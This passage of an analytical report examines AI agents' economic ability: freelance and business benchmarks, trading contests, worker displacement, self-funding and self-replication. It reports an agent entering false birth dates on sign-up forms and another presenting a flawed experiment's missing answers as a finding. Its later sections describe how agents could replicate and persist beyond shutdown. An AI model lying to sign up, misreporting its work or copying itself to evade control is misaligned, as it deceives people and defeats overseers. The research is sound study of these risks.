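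Some agents did not follow their own plans. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for the Kelly criterion but never managed to use it, and it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. One GPT-5.4 agent concluded that it could not beat the odds and bet pennies for the rest of the season, much as Astra barely advertised in MMM-Bench.

### When a winning run means skill

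*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a trading agent's simulated account gained 34.5% from March to August 2026, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 gained 14.4%. But the account also had a larger drawdown than the fund, and the agent ran on fixed fallback rules in place of the language model's analysis. The result is therefore better evidence for those rules, or for luck in a rising market, than for the model's judgement.

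A short contest can make an agent look like a skilled trader. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% in Prediction Arena on 6 February, after 17 days of correct predictions. Five days later it lost 9% in a few hours when several related bets failed at once, and it finished the contest down 20%.

Success in one market may also not carry over to another. HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?* describes six weeks of live currency trading by ten families of models. It reports that DeepSeek, which came second in Alpha Arena, came last with a loss of 15.1%. Qwen came first in both contests, but it would have had a one-in-ten chance of winning again even if all ten families had been equally good.

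When enough agents compete, at least one will nearly always have a good record by chance. If ten agents without any skill each have an even chance of beating the market in a given month, the chance that at least one beats it three months in a row is 74%. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. An alpha of less than about 14% would not be statistically significant after a single year, and detecting a true alpha of 5% would take roughly eight years. Wang's individual runs therefore can't rule out modest skill, but the negative average across all 91 runs makes it unlikely that these models had much.

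Tests on past data have two further problems. First, the model may remember what happened. Without any market data, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly recalled 75% of the time whether a stock had risen or fallen over a given 20-day period in 2022, although showing it the companies' names did not improve its trading forecasts. Second, a test can reveal news too early. Wang tested a simple rule that traded on company news. When the test matched headlines to prices by date, the rule could trade at the 4 p.m. price on news that came out that evening, and it gained 0.32% per trade. With the correct publication times, and trades at the next opening, it lost 0.07%.

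Agents are better at carrying out a strategy than at finding one. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% in cash in uncertain markets, it held less in shares in all six comparisons, and its maximum drawdown shrank by 9.4 percentage points. An owner with private information or a proven strategy might profit from using such an agent, but the owner, not the agent, would have discovered the opportunity.

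## Paid tasks and the displacement of workers

A client who posts a paid job has already noticed a need, set a budget and described what to deliver. An agent that takes the job doesn't have to discover an opportunity or advertise. It only has to do the work well enough for the client to pay. Most people earn their living by doing work that someone else has specified, so tests of paid tasks are better evidence about worker displacement than tests of entrepreneurship are.

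### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an agent can finish a whole freelance project well enough for a client to accept it. Its 240 projects, which professionals had already completed for pay, include architectural plans, animated advertisements, 3D models, music and web apps. According to Scale AI, the data company that built the index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

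The agent receives the client's brief and files, but not the professional's work. In one project, it gets only a voice recording and has to produce a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators then compare the result with what the professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good.

In October 2025, the best agent, from the Chinese company Manus, succeeded at six projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Tech Brew's *AI agents still majorly struggle with real-world work* reports that it would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that the projects were worth. Its six successes were therefore worth $287 on average, compared with $600 for all the projects. Many agents failed in basic ways, such as submitting empty files or ignoring part of the brief.

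The highest published rate is now 15.8%, or about 38 projects. Claude Fable 5 reached it in July 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 (8.3%) and GPT-5.5 (6.3%). Some articles give Fable 5's score as 16.1% because the evaluators had at first judged only 218 of its projects, as 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026) explains.

Better scaffolds probably account for part of the increase. In Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent played a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. This review helped because agents tend to overrate their own work.

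The budgets make it possible to estimate whether such an agent could make a living. If it took on every project and was paid only when the client accepted the result, its average income per project would be the automation rate multiplied by the average fee of $600.

| Model | Automation rate | Average income per project | Most it could spend per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $38 | $50 |
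| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

The agents often spent less than the maximum, so all three might have made a small profit. But if the projects Fable 5 completed successfully paid as little as those Manus did, it would have earned only about $45 per project attempted. The calculation also assumes a steady supply of new clients, but a freelancer whose clients reject five projects out of six would soon have reviews that put new clients off.

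Some of the agents' work looks better than it is. One project asked for a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and malformed. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent judge the work, the agent gave GPT-5.5 an automation rate of 17.9%, almost three times the human evaluators' figure. A business that used one agent to check another's work could easily send faulty products to its customers.

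Agents did not do worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models still cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they take only minutes to do some coding or digital art that takes a person hours. How long a project takes a freelancer is therefore a poor guide to how soon an agent could do it.

Outsiders can't easily check the index. Epoch AI's benchmark review, *Remote Labor Index*, gives the verdict "Not enough info".

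### Other ways to put a price on work

Earlier tests also attached money or expert judgement to tasks, and their scores were much higher. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) built *SWE-Lancer* from 1,488 software tasks for which clients on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, had paid $1 million in total. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have earned a little over $400,000. But more than half of the available money was for management tasks, which were much easier than fixing bugs because the model only had to choose the best of several proposals that freelancers had written.

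*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), also from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and property management. Experienced professionals wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. In the original test, the best model's work was at least as good as the professional's about 48% of the time. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. The same model's automation rate on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5%.

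Judges in the two tests answer much the same question, so most of the gap must come from the tasks. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* attributes the gap to differences in the tasks' content and context. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models do easily. Many freelance projects require design software, and the agent has to look at the result and notice any mistakes.

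Even a perfect score on either test would not mean that an agent could do a whole job. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) argues that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show this. For example, an accountant's task in such a test comes with the right files attached, while a real accountant may first have to find out who has them. Many such tests also start from official lists of what each occupation involves, and these lists are incomplete. *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that Stanford researchers interviewed 132 workers in six occupations and found 79 tasks with no counterpart in the standard US database.

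Newer tests concentrate on expensive work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, on which Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5%. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and law, where they think the best models will matter most. GPT-6.2 Astra scores highest on it, despite weak results in software engineering. They add that many ordinary tasks are already not worth the price of running Claude Fable 5.2. A model that is good enough to replace a worker can therefore still be too expensive to use.

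Upwork tested AI agents on 322 jobs that its freelancers had already completed. According to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You*, expert freelancers wrote 5 to 20 requirements for each job, and a job did not count as complete if the agent missed a critical one. The article considers these jobs unusually favourable to automation and argues that the amount of human help the agents needed to finish them is the more useful finding.

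### ClawWork's $19,915

*ClawWork* is a simulation that gives each agent $10 and 220 professional tasks, charges it for all the text it produces, and declares it bankrupt if its money runs out. The best agent, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, finished with $19,915.68. This result is the source of the widely quoted claim that an agent earned $19,915 in eight hours.

The agent's balance is closer to a test score in dollars than to income, because no client paid any of the money. The tasks come from GDPval, and a language model grades the agent's work. The program credits the agent with a payment based on the grade and on what a professional would earn in the time the task usually takes.

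This payment method also rewards mediocre work. The winning agent's average quality score was 61.6%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned $15,757 with an average of 43.3%. A client who received a legal review that scored 43% would probably pay nothing and might ask for compensation. The simulated market also has unlimited demand, and the agent never has to find a client, compete on price or wait for payment.

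The market in *ClawWork* is unrealistic. The winner's income and final balance imply that it spent only $8.70 on running the model. If anyone could turn $8.70 into almost $20,000 in a working day, many others would do the same, and the price of the work would collapse. *ClawWork* is useful for comparing what different models cost for work of similar quality, but it provides no evidence that an agent can earn a living.

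### An employer's own standard

A more demanding test is whether an employer would accept an agent's work if an employee had submitted it. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own offices. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

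Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar round in October that shows how the models fell short. It included 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. In one task, Astra ran an experiment on other models but did not let them write enough text, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do, which a manager who didn't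 know how the experiment worked might have believed.

The average score also understates progress, because Epoch removes tasks that models have mastered. Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. Displacement will probably happen this way in many organisations, with employers handing a task to an agent once it does the task well enough, long before it can do anyone's whole job.

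The test's main weakness is its small size. Eleven tasks at one research organisation can't represent office work in general, and some of the requirements reflect Epoch's own preferences for charts.

### How an unreliable agent can replace people

Agents may displace workers even though they can't run a business or finish most projects alone, because a person who uses them can do work that used to take several people.

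How much time an agent saves depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a project takes a person *H* hours, the agent succeeds with probability *s*, and checking its work takes *c* hours. If the person has to redo every failed project from the beginning, the average human time per project is

**c + (1 − s) × H**

Using the agent saves time only if *c* is less than *s* × *H*. For an 11.5-hour project at the October 2025 success rate of 2.5%, the check would have to take less than 17 minutes, which leaves little time to do more than open the files. At Fable 5's 15.8% success rate, the check can take up to an hour and 49 minutes.

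If a person spends an hour checking each of the agent's attempts and redoes the failed tasks from scratch, the average human time per task falls only slightly, from 11.5 hours to 10.7. But a failed attempt is often a useful draft. If a person can repair it in five hours, the average falls to 5.2 hours, and one person can do the work of two, even though the agent's success rate is only 15.8%. The automation rate can therefore be a poor guide to the number of people a business needs.

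Whether anyone then loses work depends on demand. If the business passes on its savings and clients order more than twice as much, it needs more people than before. If they order only 50% more, it needs about a third fewer. Clients might order many more animated videos if they were cheaper, but few would order more tax returns.

Success in a simulation is equally weak evidence that displacement will happen, because simulated customers don't care whether a person or an AI runs the vending machine. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which examines 921 US occupations, lists reasons why an occupation can survive even if AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, institutions may require someone to be accountable, and the job may need physical presence or judgement. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a reassuring answer, but the reasons are sound. For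 example, a bank that lends money for a new house may want an engineer to sign the plans so that it can sue the engineer if they are wrong.

Mistakes in work for important clients can be expensive, which gives businesses a reason to keep people involved. Fortune (2026) mentions two reports that the consultancy Deloitte produced for governments in 2025 as an example of the trouble companies have had with full automation. Deloitte refunded part of its fee for one of them, an Australian report written with the help of AI, after a researcher found that it cited nonexistent sources.

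### Employees

Workers may lose opportunities without being laid off. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US reported that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall comes from people employers never hired, not from layoffs. The report names AI as a possible cause.

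The decline began only a month after the release of GPT-4, when HustleGPT could not produce a working shop. This makes the decline harder to attribute to employers giving new work to AI while keeping their existing staff, although the pattern otherwise fits that explanation. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, so some slowdown was likely anyway. The size of the gap also depends on assuming that the earlier trend would have continued. Better evidence would compare white-collar jobs that AI can largely do with similar jobs that it can't.

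The figure for layoffs is much smaller. Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* cites the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which counted more than 100,000 job cuts that companies attributed to AI in the first half of 2026. US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people every month, so this is around 1% of the total over six months. The count misses cuts caused by AI if companies don't mention it, but it may include cuts that companies blamed on AI and would have made anyway, since investors tend to prefer automation to falling sales as a reason.

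In a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five workers said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. The most common such task was analysing data, which 7.1% mentioned. Someone whose colleague stops asking for help with a spreadsheet does not necessarily lose any income.

Managers and the people they manage face different risks. The agents that ran a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm took over a manager's job but hired clerks and baristas for the other work.

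### Freelancers

Freelancers are more exposed to displacement than employees because a client can replace them by not placing the next order. The client does not have to announce layoffs or pay compensation, and the loss is visible only as fewer job postings.

The most detailed evidence comes from Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After the release of ChatGPT, demand in the categories most exposed to language models fell by about 7%, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more useful because clients increasingly chose cheaper freelancers.

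Experienced freelancers could be hurt even if the total amount of work recovers. A translator with 500 good reviews used to be able to charge more than a newcomer, but those reviews are worth less if clients think anyone with a chatbot can produce an acceptable translation.

Work for newcomers has also declined. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1% for all projects. In 2025, job postings fell in 11 of 12 main categories, including by 32% in writing and 20% in translation. Upwork told investors that AI was affecting contracts worth $500 or less. These are often jobs, such as making a poster or writing a few product descriptions, that clients can now do with a chatbot.

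These falls are much larger than the 7% in Siddiq and Zhang's study, but they are weaker evidence about AI because postings fell across the whole platform. Part of the decline probably has other causes, such as clients moving elsewhere. The difference of about ten percentage points between entry-level projects and the whole market is more informative, though it doesn't prove that AI was the cause.

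New work has replaced some of what disappeared. Contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year, according to 虎嗅网, while average income per contract fell by 13%, which implies that total income from these contracts rose by about 65%. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, also found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from this kind of work, but the finding is plausible. Beginners are less likely to benefit, since nearly half of the new AI projects in IT and networking require expert-level experience.

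### Small business owners

Small business owners can lose income without losing a job, because a competitor using AI may charge less or their customers may start doing the work themselves. All fifteen companies run entirely by agents in the 77-hour test lost money, which suggests that such companies are not yet much of a threat. A human competitor who uses agents for routine work is more dangerous, because that person can also win customers' trust and open an advertising account.

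AI can also help business owners, but not all of them equally. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) ran a five-month trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya. They randomly gave some owners a GPT-4-based business adviser they could message on WhatsApp, and the others a standard business guide. The adviser made no difference on average. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the trial gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses had been doing badly lost about 8%.

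The struggling owners tended to ask for advice on harder problems than the other group did. An adviser can suggest lower prices to any shop with few customers. A shop with healthy margins can try this and stop if it fails, but one already close to a loss may not survive the attempt. The models in the trial are now very old, and newer ones may give better advice. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that cheap AI will mainly help the weakest businesses, and it suggests that human judgement about which advice to follow can matter as much as the advice.

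Some of the clearest winners are people who already had skills and customers. 虎嗅网 gives the example of an experienced marketing consultant who used AI to take on twice as many clients and raised the hourly rate by 20%. Unless the number of clients looking for a consultant also doubled, some of the new ones must have come from other consultants. This kind of displacement is hard to measure because the work moves from one consultant to another without any business replacing a worker with AI.

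A single founder can now also run what looks like a much larger company, as Ben Cera does with Polsia. But Polsia's customers' companies earn very little on average, so his success with agents doesn't show that the many people who might lose work could do the same.

### How fast it might happen

The main argument for rapid replacement is that AI is improving quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in about nine months, and the models that reached it are no longer the newest. Businesses can hand over one type of project at a time, so they do not have to wait for a score of 100%. Generative AI has also spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, reaching about 53% of the population within three years, according to an estimate in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

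Rapid improvement could still be gradual. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's work on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. It found that AI mostly improves across many tasks at once and rarely jumps from useless to excellent in a narrow area. Workers may therefore get some warning before AI can do their tasks. But moving to a similar occupation would offer less protection, because AI is probably improving there too.

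Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept most of this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, but make the case for slow change. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. Epoch's tests fit this description, since the models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments or interpreting the results.

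An insurance company that buys an excellent agent still has to connect it to old records, decide who is responsible for its errors, and persuade regulators and staff to accept it. Potts (2026), in *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*, reports that research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found workplaces are using AI less than the industry's claims suggest. Work can change slowly even when many people use a chatbot at home or for an occasional email.

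The two sides disagree mainly about how long businesses will keep paying people to check AI's work, and less about what AI can do. The prediction of rapid change already looks more accurate for freelancers, because a client can switch to AI in an afternoon without reorganising anything. For employees of large organisations, the evidence so far fits slow change better, although the missing white-collar jobs could be an early sign of faster change.

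New firms could make the obstacles inside established companies matter less. A founder who builds an insurance broker around agents has no existing departments to reorganise, although customers and regulators may still be slow to trust the firm. If such firms win many customers, established companies could lose business, and their employees could lose jobs, before those companies have decided how to use AI.

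## Covering costs and acquiring resources

An agent in a business test can lose money while someone else pays its bills. An agent that covered its own costs would not need that funding. Backlund and Petersson had this in mind when they designed the first Vending-Bench. They point out that many useful applications of AI require the ability to acquire capital, but so do many hypothetical scenarios in which AI becomes dangerous. They also recognise that developers who train their models to do well on such a test may advance the ability they meant to warn about. Anthropic called its office shop a good preliminary test of AI's ability to manage and acquire economic resources.

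### When an agent breaks even

In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu and colleagues give a condition for an agent to pay its own way:

**expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction + retry costs**

Both sides of the condition cover the same period, such as a day or a week. Cloud costs are the charges for rented computing and storage, and transaction costs are the fees on cryptocurrency payments. The condition suits an agent that sells digital work, such as programming. A shop would also have to include the cost of its goods, and most new companies would have to include advertising.

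Whether a job is worth taking can depend on how many attempts it needs. Suppose a client pays $15 for a small program, each attempt costs $5 in inference, and one attempt in four succeeds. The agent needs four attempts on average, so it spends an average of $20 per finished program and loses $5.

These costs are hard to predict. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* examined eight models on a standard set of software problems and found that one run could use up to 30 times as much text as another run on the same task. Using more text did not make the agents more accurate, and accuracy often peaked at a moderate cost. Human experts' ratings of a task's difficulty also predicted its cost poorly. An agent that quotes a fixed price before starting work therefore risks spending more than it earns.

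Breaking even on average does not guarantee survival either. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a currency for agents, describes an agent's treasury as its previous balance plus revenue minus operating costs. An agent that can't pay for inference is effectively offline. Suppose an agent costs $25 a day to run and has a 10% chance each day of making a $300 sale. Its average profit is $5 a day. But if it starts with $100, it can last only four days without a sale, and it has a 66% chance of not making one in that time. It would need about $725 to have a 95% chance of reaching its first sale.

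Falling prices make the condition easier to meet. Fortune (2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the effective price American businesses pay for AI is dropping fast. But an agent's competitors also pay less, and so do customers who could use a model themselves. If an agent charges $15 for work that now costs $2 in inference, others will soon offer it for $10, just as Schumpeter's imitators brought down the price of cloth. An agent will benefit much more from cheaper inference if it has something its rivals can't copy.

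### From tool to independent agent

Qu and colleagues divide the path from an ordinary agent to a self-sovereign one into four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | How people could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's money, accounts and computers | The sponsor ends the program or cancels its access |
| 2. Self-funding | Earn enough to buy its own inference, tools and computing | Its host or account provider shuts it down |
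| 3. Replicating | Rent new machines and start working copies of itself | Providers remove copies faster than it can replace them |
| 4. Adapting | Also test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single organisation can direct or control it |

The agents in the shops, start-ups and trading contests were all at the first level, because a company or user supplied their accounts and paid for their inference.

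Replication makes an agent less dependent on any one host. The agent rents another machine, transfers its code, memory and the keys to its money, and starts a copy that can keep working if the original stops. According to Qu and colleagues, replication becomes a practical way to persist when new copies appear faster than they can be taken down.

Copying a business that loses money multiplies the losses, so ten copies that each lose $5 a day together lose $50 a day. Copies that sell the same service also compete for the same customers. Replication therefore helps an agent persist only if it already has large savings or a profitable business with room to expand.

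The developer may want to keep some of the profit. Each copy could have its own wallet, all copies could share one with the developer, or each could keep a private wallet and pay part of its surplus into a shared one, like a tax. A developer who shares a wallet can also hinder the agents by emptying it. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If so, the earliest self-funding agents would still have an owner with a financial reason to watch them.

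The fourth level matters because sources of income don't last. Websites change their rules, competitors copy successful services, and customers lose interest. Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account and cryptocurrency wallet, is an early example of an agent with some financial independence. Another project, Spore.fun, lets agents reproduce and compete. But most such agents rely on a single source of income, typically issuing memecoins, so a change in one platform's policies could cut off their income.

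### Inference bills in simulations

Simulated businesses easily break even, at least on inference costs. Andon Labs published the inference cost of having three models each run a vending machine for a simulated year. The table compares that cost with each model's gain, which is its final balance minus the $500 starting balance.

| Model | Gain | Inference cost | Gain minus inference | Gain per dollar of inference |
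|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,015 | $810 | $14,205 | $18.54 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $13,928 | $104 | $13,824 | $133.92 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $8,735 | $476 | $8,259 | $18.35 |

For someone with a single vending machine, the choice between the two GPT-6 models hardly matters. Astra costs $706 more than Sol and gains $1,087 more, so it comes out $381 ahead, which is well within the spread of Astra's results. But someone with many good locations should prefer Sol. Running one machine with Astra for a year costs $810, which would pay for Sol to run seven. Those seven would gain about $97,000 in total if each did as well as the first, though the owner would also need $500 to stock each machine.

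These calculations may count inference twice. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an automated summary of the test, lists a charge of $100 per million output tokens among the agent's instructions. Andon Labs calculates the real cost of each run separately, from the model providers' prices. If the simulation deducts this charge, the final balances already account for inference, and the models did better than the table suggests.

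Andon Labs says that models average 60 to 100 million output tokens per run, which would cost $6,000 to $10,000 at the simulated price. That is far more than any of the real bills in the table. Whether or not the simulation deducts this charge, all three models earned many times what they cost to run.

AutoVend, the simulation with 20 vending machines, shows how much a ranking of models can change when inference costs are included. Shi and colleagues calculated each model's growth in net assets per dollar spent on inference.

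| Model | Growth in net assets | Growth per dollar of inference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 269,350 yuan | 1,117 yuan |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 108,430 yuan | 7,023 yuan |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93,920 yuan | 31,010 yuan |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 63,040 yuan | 3,235 yuan |
| Kimi K3 | 51,520 yuan | 1,920 yuan |

When inference costs are taken into account, GPT-6.1 Sol drops from first place to last, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rises from third to first. Sol's inference cost about 80 times as much as DeepSeek's, but its assets grew only 2.9 times as much.

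Choosing DeepSeek for its return per dollar of inference would usually be a mistake. Based on the figures, a run cost roughly $240 with Sol and $3 with DeepSeek. At about seven yuan to the dollar, an owner who chose DeepSeek would save $237 and give up around $25,000 in growth. Return per dollar of inference is a useful guide when inference is a large part of the budget or when the owner can spend the savings on running more businesses. In AutoVend, inference cost very little compared with what the machines could earn.

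### Inference bills in real businesses

Real businesses have had the opposite problem. In its second test, Bottleneck Labs spent around $2,800 on inference, almost 90% of the total cost, and $360 on everything else. The seven agents earned nothing from customers. Inference cost about $133 per agent per day, although nearly all the agents spent most of their time waiting.

*$4,999 spent. $207 earned. 7 products. The Day 30 Report is live* describes a similar gap at a small software company run by eleven agents, where the only human was a board member who set the direction. By day 30, after ten days of active work, the agents had completed 1,507 tasks and launched seven products. Inference cost an average of $3.32 per task, while revenue averaged 14 cents per task. The company says its costs fell from 121 times its revenue to 19 times. It concluded that reaching customers was harder than building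 products, as the agents in the two real-money tests also found.

A much smaller business might cover its costs. Qu and colleagues cite a LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. They also mention that the model MiniMax M2.5 can cost as little as a dollar an hour to run. Running an agent nonstop at that price would cost $168 a week, leaving $32 for hosting and other expenses. However, the earnings and the running cost come from different systems, and one good week is weak evidence of what an agent would earn in the next. A website that pays for blog posts may also stop buying them from an author who submits 2,000.

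*I gave my AI agent $50* reports that an agent called Earendel met its owner's challenge to turn $50 into the $750 it needed for a Mac Mini. On the first day, Earendel released a free collection of AI prompts it had made. It was downloaded by 43 people, one of whom chose to pay $3.55. Downloads rose to 156 the next day, when a Reddit post by the owner received more than 200,000 views and brought in much of the audience.

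An agent has one financial advantage over a human business owner, who has living expenses even when there are no customers. It can stop running between jobs and pay only for storage and a simple program that restarts it when an order arrives. Qu and colleagues therefore argue that an agent does not have to be profitable all the time or in every kind of work. A single narrow service that earned more than it cost, even occasionally, could be enough.

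### Identity, contracts and payment

An agent with $10,000 may still be unable to spend it, because banks and payment companies must check their customers' identities and usually ask for a name, an address and official identification. *I'm an AI Agent Trying to Earn $1,000 in 7 Days*, a blog post written in the name of an agent called Atlas, says the agent had a cryptocurrency wallet and had created its own account on the code-sharing site GitHub. But it could not pass identity checks, sign legal documents or download mobile apps, and its owner paid for its inference.

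In the real-money tests, researchers supplied the bank accounts and ways to take payments. This was reasonable for testing business ability, but the tests provide very little evidence about whether an agent could have obtained these things alone. At least one bank now lets agents open and manage business accounts, but the business still needs a legally recognised owner.

The same problem affects contracts. Legal systems do not treat an AI system as an independent legal actor, so responsibility for what it does usually falls on its developer or operator. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability lawsuit to proceed against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. A landlord who rented a shop to an agent with no owner would have nobody to sue for unpaid rent, which is a good reason to refuse.

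Qu and colleagues consider giving such agents a limited legal status, somewhat like a company's. A court could then fine an agent, seize its funds or require it to carry insurance. This would help people harmed by an agent, but developers could use it to avoid responsibility. Qu and colleagues would therefore also keep some liability for anyone who materially enables or benefits from the agent. Landlords and suppliers might also become more willing to deal with agents they could take to court, though Qu and colleagues do not discuss this.

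Websites' rules are another barrier. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept terms of service on behalf of its companies, while Gemini 4 Neon entered false birth dates to complete sign-up forms. These rules hold back scrupulous agents more than dishonest ones. If only agents willing to lie can open accounts on their own, the first agents to become independent may be among the least trustworthy.

Cryptocurrency removes some of these barriers. Whoever holds the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it, and no bank has to approve the owner. Some services already accept cryptocurrency for inference, including OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. Cloud services that accept it for computing are emerging. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that agents use smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, to divide their income automatically between inference, hired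 help and a minimum reserve. New payment systems such as x402 and Google's AP2 let software authorise payments without a person approving each one.

These systems mainly help an agent spend money. A builder who needs a permit report probably wants to pay by card, so the agent needs a payment processor such as Stripe, which has to know whom it is paying. An agent that accepts only cryptocurrency avoids this problem but loses most of its potential customers.

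*ClawCoin* proposes a currency tied to the cost of a standard amount of computing, because how much computing an agent can buy with $100 varies with prices. This might help a profitable agent plan ahead, but it would not help one without customers.

The experience of the start-up Locus suggests that weak earning ability currently limits agents more than the lack of a wallet does. Locus first offered wallets that let agents spend money within limits set by their owners. Users asked why they should give an agent money when it had nothing to buy, so Locus added web hosting, more than 40 paid data services and a way for agents to take payments. Users then asked why they should give an agent money if it couldn't earn any back. Locus now sells an agent that is supposed to run its user's business.

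Agents can also use a platform called RentAHuman to hire people for physical tasks the agents can't do. The work could be harmless, such as photographing a shop window, but Qu and colleagues worry that independent agents could become employers that use people mainly to keep the agents running, or could recruit people for crimes.

### Making a working copy

Before any agent could run a business, researchers began testing the separate abilities that an independent agent would need. In 2023, the evaluation group METR gave four simple agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources, copying themselves and adapting to obstacles. The agents completed only the easiest tasks but made some progress on the others. METR warned that the tests could not rule out much more capable agents in the near future. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute followed with RepliBench, which tests the abilities an agent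 would need to copy itself.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could complete the whole copying process. The researchers, from Fudan University in Shanghai, gave each of 32 models the same scaffold and asked it to replicate itself, without explaining how. To succeed, an agent had to gain access to a second machine, transfer its files, install the model and start a copy that responded to messages and kept working without the original.

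Eleven of the 32 models managed it. The success rate over ten trials rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion. The agents usually explored the computer first, worked out what they consisted of, and revised their plans when something failed. Some also succeeded when the second machine lacked software, disk space or full network access.

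The study mainly used models that anyone can download, because only these can make an independent copy. An agent that runs on GPT or Claude can copy its scaffold and notes to another computer, but both versions stop if OpenAI or Anthropic cuts off access to the model. An independent agent therefore can't use many of the strongest models, which are also the most likely to make a profit.

These results are strong evidence that copying software is not the main obstacle. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and today's best downloadable models are far more capable. But the test took place in virtual machines in a laboratory, and "resource acquisition" meant logging in to a computer that the researchers had made available. The agent did not have to earn money to rent the computer, pass a provider's identity check or evade a provider that wanted to shut it down.

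### Income from crime

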